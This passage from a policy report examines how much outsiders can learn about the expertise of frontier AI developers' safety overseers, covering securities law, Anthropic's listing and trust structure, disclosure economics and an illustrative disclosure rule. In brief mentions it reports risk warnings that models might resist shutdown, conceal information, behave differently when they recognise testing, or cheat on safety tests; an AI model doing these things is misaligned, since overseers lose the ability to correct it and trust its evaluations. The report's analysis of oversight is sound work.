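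Congress could replace the state laws with stricter or much weaker rules. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence and would override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite the provision on state laws. Without licensing, outsiders would need to know evaluators' backgrounds to judge their findings, as they do with safety committee members.

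If Congress did override the state laws, developers could no longer have to describe their internal governance, and New York could lose its power to ask for more. The Illinois law offers one model for avoiding this. It lets a developer follow federal rules instead, but only if those rules include independent audits at least roughly as strict as its own. The agreements with OpenAI would be harder for Congress to displace by accident because they rest on charity law and a signed contract rather than an AI statute.

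## Private companies and the stock market listings of 2026

The AI laws apply to both private and listed developers, but the American rules on directors' expertise come from securities law, which exists to inform investors. A private company usually does not have to report to the public under that law. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when they set up their safety oversight bodies. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, so outsiders can now compare what they knew about its overseers before and after the listing.

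### How a company stays outside securities law

A company starts to owe regular public reports to the SEC if it meets any of these conditions:

- It sells shares to the public, for which it must first file a registration statement.
- It lists its shares on a stock exchange such as Nasdaq.
- It has more than $10 million in assets and a class of shares with at least 2,000 holders, or at least 500 who are not "accredited investors", meaning people and institutions that the law considers wealthy or experienced enough to protect themselves.

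Congress wrote the limit on holders so that companies with many owners would have to file reports even if they had never gone public. It now covers few such companies, because employees who received their shares as pay don't count, and an investment fund normally counts as one holder however many people have put money into it. Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees with shares, and 900 funds that have invested the savings of 40,000 people. Under the rule it has 900 holders, all accredited, and doesn't have to file reports. Until 2012 the limit was 500 holders of any kind, which helped push Google and Facebook towards listing. Congress then raised the limit and excluded employees from the count.

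The rationale is that big investors can demand information themselves. They do, but usually under contracts that require them to keep it confidential. A private company that sells shares may also have to file Form D, a short notice that names its directors and executive officers but doesn't describe their careers. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, before it had filed any public report with the SEC.

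### What benefit corporations and charities disclose

Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. At least every two years, each company must send its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted that purpose, including the board's objectives, the standards for measuring progress, and the facts about how far the company has succeeded.

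The board chooses the standards. The company does not have to make the statement public unless its charter or bylaws require it to, and does not have to mention whether any director understands the subject. Experts quoted in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report, thought Anthropic's arrangements gave it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

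Listing makes it easier for stockholders to sue directors under this law for failing to balance the three interests. Those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic listed at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, so 2% would cost about $30 billion. A court would still generally uphold any decision that the directors made on an informed basis and without a conflict of interest, unless nobody of sound judgement could have approved it. A stockholder might argue that directors who could not follow a safety report were not informed. A person who is harmed by a model but owns no shares can't bring this kind of suit.

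Charities disclose more to the public than private companies do. Like other large American charities, the OpenAI Foundation files a public yearly tax return, Form 990. The form lists every director and officer with their pay and average weekly hours. The charity must also report how many directors are independent, and whether the board and any committee that can act for it kept records of their meetings. The members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sit on the Foundation's board, so the form includes their names and gives some idea of how much time they spend on the Foundation's work.

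But Form 990 does not require charities to disclose directors' qualifications, the members of each committee or anything in the meeting records. With an extension, a charity can also file as late as mid-November for the previous calendar year, so a return covering Paul Christiano's first months as a director might not appear until November 2027.

### Britain's rule for large private companies

Britain requires private companies to disclose more about their governance than the United States does. In 2016 the privately owned department store chain BHS collapsed with a large pension deficit. Two years later the government made very large private companies report on their governance. The rule covers companies with more than 2,000 employees, or with both turnover above £200 million and total assets above £2 billion. Every year such a company must state which corporate governance code it applies,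 how it does so, and where and why it departs from the code. If it applies no code, it must explain why and describe its governance arrangements. It must make the statement available on a website.

A group led by James Wates wrote a code for these companies in 2018. The Wates Principles are six broad statements on subjects such as purpose, board composition, risk and pay. The one on composition calls for a balance of skills, backgrounds, experience and knowledge. A company that adopts the Principles has to explain how it applies each of them. This avoids a weakness of the code for listed companies, which usually requires no explanation from a company that complies fully. But the Principles don't define any kind of expert, so a company could describe its board's "balance of skills" in a paragraph that would fit any other company.

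Google DeepMind's main British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, is a subsidiary of Google's parent, Alphabet, but that does not exempt it from the rule. Its reported turnover of more than £1 billion a year, mostly from research for other Alphabet companies, is well above the turnover threshold. The rule therefore applies in any year when its total assets exceed £2 billion or when it itself employs more than 2,000 people, not counting Google's employees in other countries. Anyone can find these figures in the accounts it files at Companies House, the public register, which also lists its directors.

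Even then, the statement would cover only the subsidiary's legal board. Neither the rule nor the Wates Principles would require the company to name the members of Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council or its other internal councils, which are separate bodies.

### What outsiders could learn about Anthropic before it filed

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, described how the company's governance worked in early October 2026. Its main source was Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, which anyone can obtain from Delaware. Two documents that might have settled the remaining questions were not public: the agreement that governs the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), and a voting agreement that might have bound the trust to choose directors in certain ways. The trust does not have to make public filings of its own.

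Readers of the company's announcements could also have been wrong about who held a majority on the board. When Vas Narasimhan became a director, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now outnumbered the others. Jay Kreps, also chosen by the trust, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and according to loops, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break most ties.

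By then Anthropic had written much of its prospectus, the main part of the registration statement. It submitted a draft confidentially on 1 June. The SEC allows this so that its staff can ask for changes before the public and competitors see the document. Reuters obtained a copy in September, but Anthropic did not file publicly until 26 October. Anthropic (2026) announced that the SEC had declared the registration statement effective on 18 November and that the company expected its shares to start trading the next day. The confidential review had lasted almost five months, and the public then had about three and a half weeks to study the company's governance before it could buy the shares.

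### What the filing added

A prospectus must give each director's career over the past five years and the board's reasons for choosing them. Announcements and press coverage had already outlined the careers of Anthropic's directors, so the filing mainly added what each director did on the board. The table below combines the filing with those earlier sources, and uses the account by loops for who chose each director before the listing.

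| Director | Background | Chosen by | Role in the October filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | AI researcher and co-founder of Anthropic | Common shareholders | Chief executive |
| Daniela Amodei | Co-founder of Anthropic | Common shareholders | President, chair of the board and member of the nominating committee |
| Yasmin Razavi | Venture capitalist | Preferred shareholders | Director |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | The trust | Lead independent director |
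| Vas Narasimhan | Physician and head of the drug maker Novartis | The trust | Member of the safety and risk committee |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | The trust | Member of the safety and risk committee |

Of these six, only Dario Amodei has had a career in AI research. If the other directors doubt a safety test, they can't get an expert second opinion from a fellow director who is independent of management.

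Anthropic did not have to name an audit committee financial expert in its prospectus because the SEC requires that only in annual reports. Many companies name one anyway when they go public. Financial Express, citing an amended version of the prospectus, reported that the audit committee consists entirely of independent directors. Anthropic's first annual report is due by the end of March 2027. In that report, or in a proxy statement a month later, the company must name a financial expert or explain why it has none. It must also describe the expertise of the managers who handle its cybersecurity risks.

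Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the new voting structure, in which the trust keeps its right to elect a majority of the board. A company run by the seven co-founders holds a single "Class F" share, which will carry 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors. Public investors receive Class A shares, which carry one vote each.

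The trust does not fully control its majority on the board. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust fills three of the seven seats directly and the shareholders fill another three. The trust nominates the seventh director, but appointing or removing that person requires the consent of the board's nominating committee. If the trust and the committee could not agree, the trust would have three directors on a board of six, as it did in October.

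### The safety and risk committee

The filing also named Narasimhan and Liddell as the two members of a safety and risk committee, according to a Reuters article carried by KSL. Anthropic's announcement of Narasimhan's appointment did not mention such a committee, and CMOtech noted that the company had outlined no committee role for Liddell when he joined. The SEC's prospectus form has no item requiring companies to disclose who sits on a safety committee, so Anthropic seems to have told investors more on this point than it had to.

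Narasimhan's background is more obviously relevant. Anthropic says he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, and early in his career he worked on HIV, malaria and tuberculosis programmes. He should be able to judge whether a model's help with biology would matter in practice. He also knows an industry in which companies must prove to a regulator that a product is safe before selling it, and some researchers want a similar requirement for AI developers.

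But an AI model, unlike a drug, may behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic told investors that its models' awareness of testing "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Nothing in the announced careers of Narasimhan or Liddell shows experience with this problem.

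Liddell has been chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, and was a White House deputy chief of staff during Donald Trump's first term. Anthropic praised his judgement and his record across technology, public service and governance. He would easily meet the SEC's definition of a financial expert. But his committee deals with safety, and no rule defines a safety expert, so readers have to work out how his experience applies. He may well be good at noticing when managers present figures selectively. Neither of the two members has an announced background in machine learning, alignment research or computer security, though they could get advice on all three.

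A small committee might still work well if it had good advisers and used them, but future filings won't necessarily show whether it does. A listed company's yearly proxy statement must report how often its audit, pay and nominating committees met, but not how often a safety committee did. The company must also name any director who attended fewer than 75% of the combined meetings of the board and their own committees. If Narasimhan missed most of the safety meetings but attended all the others, he could still be above 75%.

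### Claims about expertise in a legal document

In the registration statement, Anthropic said the LTBT was "intended to operate" as a body of trustees with expertise in AI safety, among other fields. At the time, none of the four trustees had a career in AI safety.

A false statement in a registration statement is riskier for a company than one in a press release, because section 11 of the Securities Act lets buyers of the shares sue over it. This gives investors some reason to trust a plain factual claim, such as the number of medicines a director has brought to market. But "intended to" describes a plan, which a company can state truthfully even if nobody on the body currently fits it. The threat of lawsuits encourages careful wording at least as much as disclosure. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the whole filing in the newsletter thezvi, concluded that the trust still looked like "a good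 governance body, not an AI safety body".

Anthropic devoted about 80 of the 261 main pages of its draft prospectus to risks. It warned that its models might resist shutdown, conceal information, or develop abilities that nobody notices until after release. But the draft included no figure for what the company spends on safety, and Stokel-Walker reported that it doesn't make clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told him that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement to leave that decision to the board. The members of the safety and risk committee are now public, but outsiders don't know whether they can stop a launch.

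### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI also filed confidentially in June 2026 but has not filed publicly. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that OpenAI does not plan to list before 2027. Business Today reported that Sam Altman attributed the delay to safety concerns. Until OpenAI files publicly, securities law gives outsiders no more information about its overseers than they had before June.

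A public filing might add less about the SSC than people expect. The rules on directors' qualifications apply to directors of the company that sells the shares, and Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the committee's two AI safety specialists, are only observers on that company's board. California's condition that the SSC's chair stay off that board makes him more independent, but it also puts his qualifications outside the ordinary disclosure rules. OpenAI would probably have to describe the committee anyway, since investors would want to know about a body that can halt a product launch. The company and its lawyers would largely decide how fully to describe the members' expertise.

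Anthropic's trustees are in much the same position, because they elect directors of the listed company but are not directors themselves.

xAI reached the stock market by a different route. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, now owns it, and SpaceX listed in June 2026. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz call Anthropic the first frontier AI lab to list, which is true of companies that listed mainly as AI developers. SpaceX gave about 38 of the 277 pages of its prospectus to risks, under half of Anthropic's total, for a business that includes rockets and satellites as well as AI.

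Buyers of SpaceX shares can read about the careers of SpaceX's directors, but the disclosure rules for directors don't cover the employees whom xAI planned to put in charge of particular risks. SpaceX also has to explain only why it chose each director for its own board, and decades of aerospace experience would be reason enough. It doesn't have to disclose whether any director understands how xAI tests its models.

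### Shareholders who cannot outvote the board

Comply or explain depends on shareholders acting on the reasons companies give, but public shareholders' votes can have little effect at Anthropic. Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the votes on general matters, according to Financial Express, so the founders can defeat any ordinary proposal. If Anthropic were subject to the British code and its founders backed the board, about 40% of the public votes would have to be cast against the board to reach 20% of the total, the level at which the code calls for a response.

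Public shareholders have even less influence over the safety and risk committee. Narasimhan is one of the trust's directors, and loops inferred by elimination that Liddell is another. Normally, only the trust elects and removes such directors. Even if every public shareholder decided that neither man was qualified to judge AI risk, they could not vote on either seat and would have to persuade the trustees to act.

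Nasdaq's exemptions for controlled companies further weaken outside influence. A controlled company is a listed company in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. It must have an independent audit committee, but it does not need a majority of independent directors or fully independent pay and nominating committees. Anthropic qualifies as a controlled company but uses the exemption only for its nominating committee, on which Daniela Amodei sits.

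KSL reported that Anthropic is a controlled company because of the trust's power over the board. That status gives the company an exemption, which it uses to put a founder on the committee whose consent the trust needs for the seventh director. One could defend this because the founders know the company's technology and should have a voice in who oversees it, but they also run the business that the seventh director would oversee, and that director's vote could decide a split board.

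If most of the founders are eventually gone, their special share will expire and the board will split into three groups, each serving three-year terms. Public shareholders would then have more votes, but each director would be up for election only every three years.

Some shareholders can still sell, but a fund that tracks an index has to hold the companies in it, even if their explanations are poor. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz wrote that investors expected Anthropic to join indexes such as the Nasdaq 100 quickly.

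### Whether investors would want the right thing

Giving shareholders more power would not necessarily make Anthropic safer, because they lose money when a safety committee delays a profitable model. HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that legal experts told NPR the demands of being a public company could cloud such decisions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its choices "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests".

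The best argument for insulating the company from shareholders is that they may mostly want faster launches. If so, disclosure that helps them pressure the board could work against safety. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave La Nación the example of Twitter's directors, who might have thought Elon Musk the wrong owner but would have breached their duties by refusing his very high offer. A public benefit corporation gives its directors grounds to refuse such an offer.

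Investors' interests partly overlap with the public's. A disaster would hurt Anthropic's shares, and an index fund that owns those shares also owns shares in the banks and hospitals that a model might help someone attack. Investors therefore have a financial reason to ask whether the safety committee is competent, but they would give little weight to harm that doesn't affect share prices.

If shareholders can't, or perhaps shouldn't, judge the board, the job falls to the trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic. But NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive. NPR reported that the founders and shareholders can also dissolve the trust if all seven founders and a majority of the shareholders with voting rights approve. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School worried that, in a dispute over whether to hold back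 a model for more tests, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their rights.

Each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion soon after the listing, and employees together held an estimated $232 billion. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces but doesn't remove their personal interest in the share price. Requiring all seven founders to agree also protects the trust, because any one of them can save it by dissenting.

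### Managers and subsidiaries

Disclosure rules for boards leave out many of the people who read the technical evidence. A listed company has to describe its executive officers as well as its directors, but the term "executive officer" covers only people who run a main part of the business or make policy for it. Members of a group like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could fall outside that definition.

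One SEC rule comes closer to requiring disclosure of safety staff's expertise. A company registering shares for the first time must identify certain "significant employees" who are not executive officers, and describe their backgrounds as fully as those of its executive officers. The rule gives research scientists as an example, but it covers people who make significant contributions to the business, and the company decides who they are. A developer would be more likely to name the scientist behind its best-selling model than the one who tests that model for dangerous abilities. Companies that already report to the SEC, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, are exempt.

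Those three companies were listed long before anyone trained a frontier model, yet their safety oversight is still harder to see than OpenAI's was when it was private. Alphabet's filings describe the directors of the parent company, whose businesses also include advertising and driverless taxis. Google DeepMind voluntarily named the leader of its AGI Safety Council in 2025.

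## How an expertise disclosure rule for AI developers could be written

### Why well-run developers might stay silent

A developer with a well-qualified safety committee has good reason to tell people about it, so a law requiring disclosure may seem unnecessary. Grossman (1981) made the general case for voluntary disclosure in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, using the example of a seller of apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100 each. The seller may say as little as he likes about the number inside but may not lie. If he promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If he promises nothing, the buyer should assume that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

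Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can omit facts but not misreport them. Buyers treat whatever he withholds with "extreme skepticism", so he reports everything, which economists call unravelling.

Suppose five developers have safety committees whose expertise deserves scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Outsiders know these scores but not which developer has which, so they give every silent developer the average score of the silent group. A developer discloses its score if that score is above the average.

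| Step | Scores of the silent developers | Score outsiders assume | Developers that now disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | Those with 4 and 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | The one with 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | The one with 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | None |

Only the developer with the worst committee stays silent, and outsiders can infer its score from its silence. No law was necessary.

In practice, most developers have disclosed little about their overseers, yet outsiders have not concluded that all of those overseers are incompetent. One reason is that expertise is harder to verify than a number of apples. Grossman noted that a doctor can easily name his medical school, but a patient might need four years of medical training to understand the doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers, and can't check a claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". For such cases Grossman suggested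 guarantees, such as a lawyer's promise to charge much less if the client loses. But a developer can't offer a convincing guarantee against a catastrophe that might kill thousands of people.

Outsiders also have limited time. Milgrom showed that if a buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman may report just the most favourable ones. A developer that gives each committee member two lines in an announcement can likewise include only the most favourable facts about that member.

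People are not suspicious enough when someone withholds information, even if it is simple and verifiable. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this with 324 people. One player saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to another player, who then guessed it. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. About 95% of players who saw a 4 or 5 revealed it, but most of those who saw a 2 hid it. They earned more by hiding it because the guesses that followed were too high on average.

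Over 45 rounds, players' behaviour reached the unravelling prediction only when they learned the true number after every round. Outsiders almost never find out how good a safety committee was, so they are more like the players who didn't learn the number after each round.

A developer may also be unsure what its audience wants. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes this as a reason for firms to disclose nothing. News that a cautious alignment researcher has joined the safety committee might reassure campaigners but worry investors who want faster launches.

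Finally, in Grossman's model the seller knows how many apples are in the box, but a developer may never have assessed its committee. Jin and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work in which sellers avoid learning about their own products so that nobody can ask them to disclose what they know. They also describe a model in which a firm withholds good news because it would later have to explain why it had stopped reporting. A developer that advertises its only alignment researcher faces this problem when the researcher leaves. A disclosure rule can address both problems by requiring the board to assess its members and report departures.

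### Current positions on AI expertise and disclosure

Few people who advise companies want such a rule. In April 2026, Gesser, Juergens and Regner, partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, warned in *Board Oversight of AI* that few people have both deep AI expertise and the qualifications to be a good director, and that those who do often have conflicts of interest. They recommended that all directors have basic AI literacy and that boards get further expertise from management and outside advisers. They did not oppose appointing an AI expert to the board if a company finds a good one, and they suggested that companies describe in their proxy statements how the board oversees AI and what expertise it draws on.

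This advice is for companies in general. Gesser and colleagues think a very small percentage of companies need an AI expert on the board because AI is so fundamental to them. Companies that train frontier models surely belong to that group.

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee has asked for more disclosure about AI, but not about expertise. It adopted its recommendation by 14 votes to two, with two abstentions, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). Companies would define what they mean by AI, disclose whether the board or a board committee oversees AI deployment, and report any material effects of that deployment on their operations and customers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The committee cited a finding that 60% of S&P 500 companies consider AI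 a material risk but only 15% disclose anything about board oversight of AI. Its proposals mainly concern companies that use AI, and would reveal little about how a developer decides whether a new model is safe.

SEC chairman Paul Atkins rejected a push for AI reporting by companies, arguing that they already have to report material AI matters, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025).

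*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) went further than the advisory committee. It proposed a permanent section on AI governance and risk in annual reports, prompt reports of serious AI incidents, and a reversal of the 2012 changes that made it easier for large companies to stay private. It used the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rules as its model. Those rules don't require companies to disclose directors' expertise, so AI rules that copied them closely wouldn't require it either.

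Proxy advisers, which advise institutional investors on how to vote, could put pressure on companies without any new law. Glass Lewis, one of the largest, wants companies that develop or use AI to disclose the board's role and how they keep directors "fully versed" in AI, according to JD Supra's *Glass Lewis Voting Policy Changes for 2025*. It does not normally oppose directors for failing to disclose this, but it may oppose them after poor oversight of AI has materially harmed shareholders, according to Weil's *Glass Lewis Policies Affecting Director Elections* (2026). The policy might therefore not cover a near miss or an accident that harmed only the public.

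Proxy advisers may also be losing influence. Glass Lewis will stop issuing a single standard voting policy in 2027, according to Paul Weiss' *Glass Lewis Releases 2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines*. A December 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to increase their oversight of such firms, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *Glass Lewis Publishes 2026 Benchmark Proxy Voting Policy Guidelines*. Even directors who lose a vote often stay on the board. In *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends*, Castro, Çelikmen and Soro (2026) counted 63 nominees at American companies who failed to win majority support in 2026, of whom only four had left their boards.

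Researchers have written more about whom AI companies should appoint than about what they should disclose. In their 2023 paper on AI ethics boards, Schuett and colleagues expected most boards to benefit from technical, ethical and legal expertise. They suggested that a special committee with enough time and knowledge choose the first members, who would then choose their own successors so that the company couldn't gradually change the board's direction. They also saw a trade-off in seniority, because executives take senior people more seriously but junior people often do the actual work. A disclosure rule could let outsiders see how a company had handled these choices.

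### An illustrative rule

The draft below is an illustration written for this report, and no legislature or regulator has proposed it. It borrows from the SEC's rule on financial experts, which lists five accounting attributes, but requires a description of each expert's experience.

1. **Bodies covered.** The rule applies to frontier AI developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, whether listed or private. It covers every board, committee, trust or management group that can approve, stop or formally advise on the training or release of a frontier model, or that elects directors who can. A person who makes these decisions alone counts as a body.
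2. **Attributes.** An AI safety expert understands how developers train and test frontier models and how a test can understate a danger; can judge whether evidence supports a claim that a model is safe enough; knows at least one relevant field in depth; and understands the body's powers. The relevant fields are machine learning, alignment, computer security, biology, and risk management in another hazardous industry.
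3. **How experts acquire them.** The person must have spent at least three years doing, reviewing or actively supervising technical work in the field, including some in the past five years. Some of the work must have involved AI models. Courses and service on the body itself do not count.
4. **Publication.** The developer names all members in its published safety framework. It identifies each expert, the person's field, and the work that gave the person each attribute.
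5. **Ties.** The developer lists each member's jobs, consultancies, research funding, shareholdings and close family ties involving the developer, its competitors, or its main investors and suppliers in the past five years. If a member later takes a job with the developer, it publishes the date on which talks began.
6. **Departures.** Within 30 days of an expert's departure, the developer publishes the date and whether the body still has an expert.
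7. **No expert.** A developer whose body has no expert states this, gives its reasons, and describes where the body gets technical advice, who chose and pays the advisers, which models the body has reviewed without an expert, and when it expects to appoint one, if it does.
8. **Protection.** The developer may withhold an employee's name for safety reasons, but must still describe the person's qualifications in general terms. Designation as an expert does not increase anyone's legal duties or liability.

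The first clause defines oversight bodies by what they do because the securities rules on directors do not cover Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's two AI safety specialists. The revenue threshold comes from the state AI laws and, like them, does not cover well-funded developers with little revenue.

The fourth clause requires a description because readers learn little from job titles. The Emirati developer G42, one of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed, identifies the members of its Frontier AI Governance Board by job title, so a reader can't tell whether any of them has tested a model. Publishing the claims in the safety framework also gives them some legal force under the state AI laws.

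Such a rule would probably have to come from a state, perhaps through New York's new AI office.

### A committee that loses its expert

Suppose a private developer has a safety committee of four outsiders: a former telecoms regulator, a statistician who has spent twenty years checking drug trials, a former head of security at a cloud computing company, and an alignment researcher who designs tests for deceptive models. The researcher, who easily qualifies as an expert, leaves on 3 March to join a competitor.

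The board decides that no one else qualifies, so the committee has no expert. The statistician may be the best of the four at spotting a badly designed test, but has never worked with AI models. The former head of security has read two years of test reports as a committee member, but that doesn't count, and her earlier work was on ordinary servers. The result seems a little harsh, since together the two have most of the attributes, but the SEC also refused to let companies combine several members' attributes to make one financial expert. The developer can describe what each of them knows in its explanation.

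A weak explanation might read:

> The committee's members have a broad range of skills and access to leading external advisers. The board continues to review the committee's composition and is confident that it remains effective.

A strong one might read:

> The committee has had no AI safety expert since 3 March, when Dr Lind left to join a competitor. One member has long experience in computer security and another in statistics, but neither has worked with AI models. Until we appoint a successor, Professor Okafor reads the full test reports and attends meetings without a vote. The committee chose her, and we pay her a fixed fee. The committee has reviewed one model since March. Professor Okafor asked staff to repeat two tests for deception, and they did so before we released the model on 20 April. Two candidates for the seat declined because they would have had to sell shares in other developers.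 We expect to appoint someone by 30 September.

The weak version doesn't admit that the expert has left. It is boilerplate of the kind that British companies have long used to explain departures from their governance code. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), which studies what annual reports disclose about AI, treats general statements about AI governance as boilerplate unless they name a specific mechanism, such as a committee with a defined remit. Its highest grade requires a specific risk and a concrete response, and "we monitor" does not count as a response. The strong explanation does well by that standard because it identifies the gap, describes what the company did about it, and gives a date.

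An outsider could still find the strong explanation unconvincing. They might ask why the company released a model in April when no voting member of the committee had worked with one, or whether Professor Okafor thought the repeated tests were good enough. The weak explanation doesn't give readers enough detail to ask such specific questions.

### Objections and replies

A rule can define AI safety expertise by the work a person has done, without requiring a licence. This would address opponents' possible objection that nobody has agreed on what makes someone an expert in the field. Accountants have professional qualifications, but a leading alignment researcher might have no relevant degree. Even the SEC's definition of a financial expert does not require a licence, and the European code of practice already lists examples of suitable qualifications for people who test models. A harder problem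 is that any definition will become outdated. A researcher who stopped working on models in 2023 has never tested one that can run for days without supervision. The draft therefore specifies recent work, and a legislature could also require a regulator to revise the definition every two years.

The shortage of candidates is more serious. People with deep AI expertise have often worked in the industry, and Gesser and colleagues mention investments in AI companies and commercial relationships with suppliers as likely conflicts of interest. Schuett and colleagues add that such people seldom have time for a second job. But a rule for frontier developers would affect few companies. If each of the twelve with safety policies wanted two experts, they would need 24 people, whereas the SEC's 2003 rule covered thousands of companies. The draft also doesn't ban conflicts or require anyone to appoint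 an expert. It lets a developer choose a researcher with shares in a competitor and leaves outsiders to decide how much that matters. Still, every specialist who joins a committee would have less time for research or for testing models for a government.

Gesser and colleagues also worry that other directors will defer to the expert, challenge management less, and stop learning about AI themselves. This could well happen, but a committee without an expert also has to defer to someone, usually the staff whose work it oversees. Delaware law makes such deference low-risk for directors, who are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on officers, employees and carefully chosen advisers for matters within those people's expertise. Appointing a second expert, as Bilal and colleagues suggested for audit committees, is a better remedy than appointing none. The draft encourages this slightly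 by requiring the developer to identify every expert instead of only one.

A developer could also appoint an expert for show. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, notes that a company may disclose a risk as symbolic compliance without seriously managing it. A company could disclose expertise in the same way. Schuett and colleagues point out that a company might pick "celebrities" for their publicity value. Under the draft, a famous person with no recent technical work would not qualify. But the draft can't stop a company from choosing a real expert who is too busy, too agreeable or too junior to change anything. A record of what the committee did would help more with this problem than a disclosure of qualifications.

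Naming members exposes them to pressure. Google announced an eight-member outside council on AI in 2019 and shut it down a week later. Schuett and colleagues describe internal petitions to remove two controversial members. Some would call that accountability, since employees objected to views the members had expressed publicly. The draft allows a developer to publish employees' qualifications without their names because of different risks, such as threats against a biologist or a foreign intelligence service's interest in an engineer. In a small field, "a virologist who has tested models for two years" might describe only a handful of people, so the description has to be fairly general.

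### Limits on compelled speech

An American rule would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists compelled speech among the concerns about transparency rules, along with privacy, security, trade secrets and delays to innovation.

A government can generally make a business disclose factual and uncontroversial information about its own services if the requirement has a reasonable purpose and is not unduly burdensome. The Supreme Court set this standard in 1985, when it held that Ohio could require lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" terms to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs.

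Courts are much less tolerant of rules that make a company express a judgement it disputes. In 2015 a federal appeals court struck down part of an SEC rule that would have made some companies declare that their products had not been found "conflict free", meaning free of minerals that finance war in central Africa. The judges thought this would force companies to confess to moral responsibility for the war. In 2024 another appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech.

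Most of the draft falls on the safer side because a member's past jobs, shareholdings and date of departure are facts. The riskiest part is the statement that a body has no AI safety expert, because a developer that considers catastrophic risks exaggerated might object to the term "AI safety expert". A legislature could reduce this risk by requiring a neutral sentence, such as "no member meets the definition in clause 2", and by letting the developer add that it disagrees with the definition. It should also accept any truthful reason for having no expert, including that the developer sees no need for one. Readers would learn something from that reason even if it didn't persuade them.

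The SEC's financial expert disclosure rule has been in force since 2003, which is an encouraging precedent. But courts have traditionally given securities regulators more leeway than other agencies, and they might not extend it to a state rule for private AI developers.

### Vetting by a regulator

A government could instead check overseers' expertise itself, as banking regulators do. In Britain, a bank can't appoint a chief risk officer or the chair of its risk committee until regulators approve the person. Under a regime that began in 2016, they consider the candidate's honesty, competence and financial soundness, and may hold an interview. The European Central Bank also asks whether directors of large banks have enough time for the job and whether the board as a whole knows enough. The public can usually learn who has approval, but the regulators' reasoning is confidential.

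Vetting has several advantages over disclosure. A regulator can test knowledge that a biography can't show, for example by asking a candidate to explain how a model might cheat on a safety test. It can assess employees without publishing information about them, and read confidential test reports to see what the job requires. It can also reject candidates, so developers would have to convince it and could no longer rely on an uninformative explanation.

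The weakness is that everyone else has to trust the regulator. In 2010 the British authorities approved Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little experience of banking, as chair of the Co-operative Bank. Three years later the bank revealed a £1.5 billion capital shortfall. Published qualifications let journalists, investors and rival experts object before the damage is done, although they don't prevent such mistakes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly argues that public disclosure lets the media, researchers and campaigners work together to hold companies to account.

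A regulator that vetted frontier AI developers' safety overseers would need its own alignment researchers and biologists, and would have to recruit them from the same small pool as the developers' oversight committees. No American agency can currently approve a developer's safety overseers, so vetting seems more like a long-term option, while a state could adopt a disclosure rule fairly quickly. The two could also be combined, with developers publishing their overseers' qualifications but giving the names of sensitive employees only to a regulator.

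### Publishing what the body did

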